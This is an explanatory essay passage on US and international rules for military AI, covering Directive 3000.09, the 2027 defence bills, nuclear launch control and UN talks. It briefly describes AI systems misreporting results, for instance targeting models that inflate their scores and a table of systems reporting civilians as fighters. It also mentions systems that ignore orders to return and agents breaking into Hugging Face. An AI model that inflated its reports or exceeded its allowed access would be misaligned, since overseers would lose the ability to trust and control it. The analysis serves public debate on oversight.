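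Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent several days teaching a robot to detect approaching people by having it learn from a group of Marines walking around. The eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. More days of ordinary walking would have improved the robot's test results without revealing any of these tricks. Tests are much more useful when the opponents are inventive, but passing one still shows only that those opponents didn't find a weakness.

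The Pentagon usually rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles and level 9 that the system has proved itself in operations. Browne and Bailey object that an AI system could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on anything unlike its training data. They would add five requirements:

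- alignment with what commanders want
- test evidence that justifies confidence in the system
- governance, including monitoring and a way to shut the system down
- suitable data
- operators who know when to trust the system and when not to

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each measure, so high accuracy couldn't make up for poor alignment. Browne and Bailey accept that tight constraints may make a system less effective, but still favour caution.

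This would force officials to check, before deploying a system, whether its objective matches what they want. The Government Accountability Office found that some Pentagon projects had not done so. But the framework is hard to apply when models are replaced quickly. Browne and Bailey point out that retraining can make a ready system unready, so a unit that changed its model every month would have to repeat the tests every month. They also designed the framework for narrow systems working under human supervision, and Agent Network may turn out to be neither narrow nor supervised.

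Commanders can also set the wrong goal, which is a harder problem. Software that helped Major General Ewell's division raise its body count in the Mekong Delta would have done what he asked. The ethical limits might have stopped it, but only if the testers had checked how many of the dead were civilians.

### Directive 3000.09 and human approval

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so the directive doesn't require someone to approve each attack.

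A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use, but the Pentagon can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Nine months after revising the directive, the Pentagon was still saying little about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Congress included a provision on the waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to the legal think tank LawAI.

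The exclusions matter more for badly specified goals. As written, the Department of Defense directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover military versions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also wouldn't cover software that ranks people as targets, unless the Pentagon accepts Bondar and Mande's argument that such software can be part of a weapon. Just Security warns that autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can harm civilians.

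Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive also requires a review every year. CSIS points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials who find the rules inconvenient a chance to loosen them every year.

A person who approves an attack can catch a mistake only if they have time to check and information the software lacks. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile diving toward the battery. British investigators later found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The soldiers made the final decision, but they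 had little to base it on except the computer's wrong classification.

Large numbers of proposed targets cause a different problem, which armies can do more about. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each needs ten minutes of review, the work takes 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army that can bomb 1,000 places a day can assign 21 officers to review them. When reviewers get 20 seconds for each target, as some did in Gaza, commanders have chosen to work at that speed. They don't have that choice in missile defence, because extra officers don't add time before a rocket arrives. People there have to use their judgement earlier, when they decide what the battery should defend and when to switch it on.

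More time is useful only if it comes with better information. Rereading the database entry for the building in Minab for ten minutes, for example, would not have helped.

### The defence bills for 2027

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried for the first time to write stronger rules into law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A provision in its draft defence bill from Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, would turn Directive 3000.09 into law, making the rules harder for the Pentagon to change (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

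The committee also tried to explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee requires that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

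The last two requirements are the most useful against a bad objective. A manual override helps only if someone realises they should use it. A record of why the software chose each target lets an investigator discover later that it was following a poor proxy for the intended goal, and reports of near misses could reveal that problem before anyone dies.

The senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so they weren't trying to slow the military down. They wanted the independent test office to confirm that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

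The House passed a different bill on 22 July. The earlier draft included steps to deploy AI models faster and train staff to use them, but it did not strengthen requirements for human control of autonomous weapons, according to ARI, an advocacy group that supports stronger requirements. Five days before the vote, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that House members from both parties had proposed a separate bill to strengthen them.

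On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two versions. The testing sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover regional test centres, an alternative route for testing some weapons, and the availability of the test office's annual reports. The part about annual reports could matter a good deal, because the Pentagon stopped publishing weapons testing reports in August.

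### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further by banning the United States from using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a similar ban in a separate bill.

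The Lima statement addresses Wiener's original case, and the two countries give up little by making it. A submarine can retaliate days after an attack, so a country with submarines doesn't need a machine that launches within seconds. A country that fears losing all its missiles in a first strike has more reason to want one. The statement also includes no inspections, and outsiders could not easily confirm what a launch computer is programmed to do.

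A bigger gap is that bad software can still mislead the person who decides. The Soviet Union's RYaN model could not launch anything, so it would have complied with the Lima statement. The Senate committee's draft also leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Human control has worked at least once under pressure. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and he could draw on knowledge that the system didn't use. A president who receives a persuasive summary from a single AI system may have neither advantage.

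### The UN talks

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or kill indiscriminately. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result.

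The main proposal would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit the targets, duration and area of use for the others. Supporters of binding rules include Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. That autumn, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about an autonomous arms race (The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*). Supporters argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that countries need common rules before these weapons spread. They can also point out that a government can rewrite its own policy in 90 days.

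The United States declined to support the resolution because it wanted to keep its lead over China and Russia. American officials have long argued that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that more precise weapons could save civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and India has called a binding treaty premature. Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility".

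In a 2022 working paper, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. Among other things, such a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and learn to exceed what people expected of it. Hardly any general would want one, so the ban would barely restrict China.

A treaty that set real limits on how large an area autonomous weapons could operate in, and for how long, would restrict the harm a badly specified one could do. It would probably not cover software that recommends targets to people, and it would be hard to enforce. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one within hours, so inspectors couldn't tell which kind they were counting. Opponents of a treaty who expect their rivals to cheat have a point, although countries have agreed on rules for cyber operations that they also can't fully verify.

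### Do commanders already have reason enough?

Some people doubt that armies need outside rules to avoid dangerous AI, because few institutions value obedience more. They argue that a general can't plan a battle around an unpredictable weapon, and that soldiers will refuse to stand next to a machine that might shoot them. On this view, Hamilton's imaginary drone would never have reached a real unit.

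There is good evidence that leaders care about keeping military AI under control. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and, in Small Wars Journal's summary, are "steerable, and controllable". He also wanted contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was partly about control too.

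The argument works when disobedience is visible and hurts the commander's own side. It works much less well when a system does exactly what it was told and the instruction was a poor proxy:

| What the system does | Will its commander notice? | Will its commander object? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks its own side | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores an order to return | Yes | Yes |
| Reports dead civilians as enemy fighters | Only if someone investigates | Less likely if superiors reward high counts |
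| Fills a daily target quota with doubtful names | The quota looks full | Probably not |

Ewell's subordinates obeyed him and gave him the kills he asked for. A commander who wants high kill counts has little reason to reject software that produces them.

Buying systems by their results can make this worse. Suppose an army tests 100 targeting models and rejects ten that disobey orders. The other 90 would all score between 60 and 80 if they reported their results accurately, but three inflate theirs by 25 points. If the army buys the model with the highest score, it will probably get one of those three. Screening for obedience didn't remove them because they never disobeyed.

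Commanders can learn to distrust a measure, though it may take a long time. In 2002, more than 30 years after Speedy Express, General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion of Afghanistan, said "we don't do body counts". Commanders can also improve a measure during a war. Ukraine gives its drone units points for hits and lets them spend the points on equipment. Officials check each claim on video, which makes it much harder to invent a kill, and they change the point values when their priorities change. In 2025 they raised the points for killing a Russian soldier from 6 to 12. Even so, soldiers have complained that some crews waste drones on already wrecked vehicles, because a second hit can earn points too.
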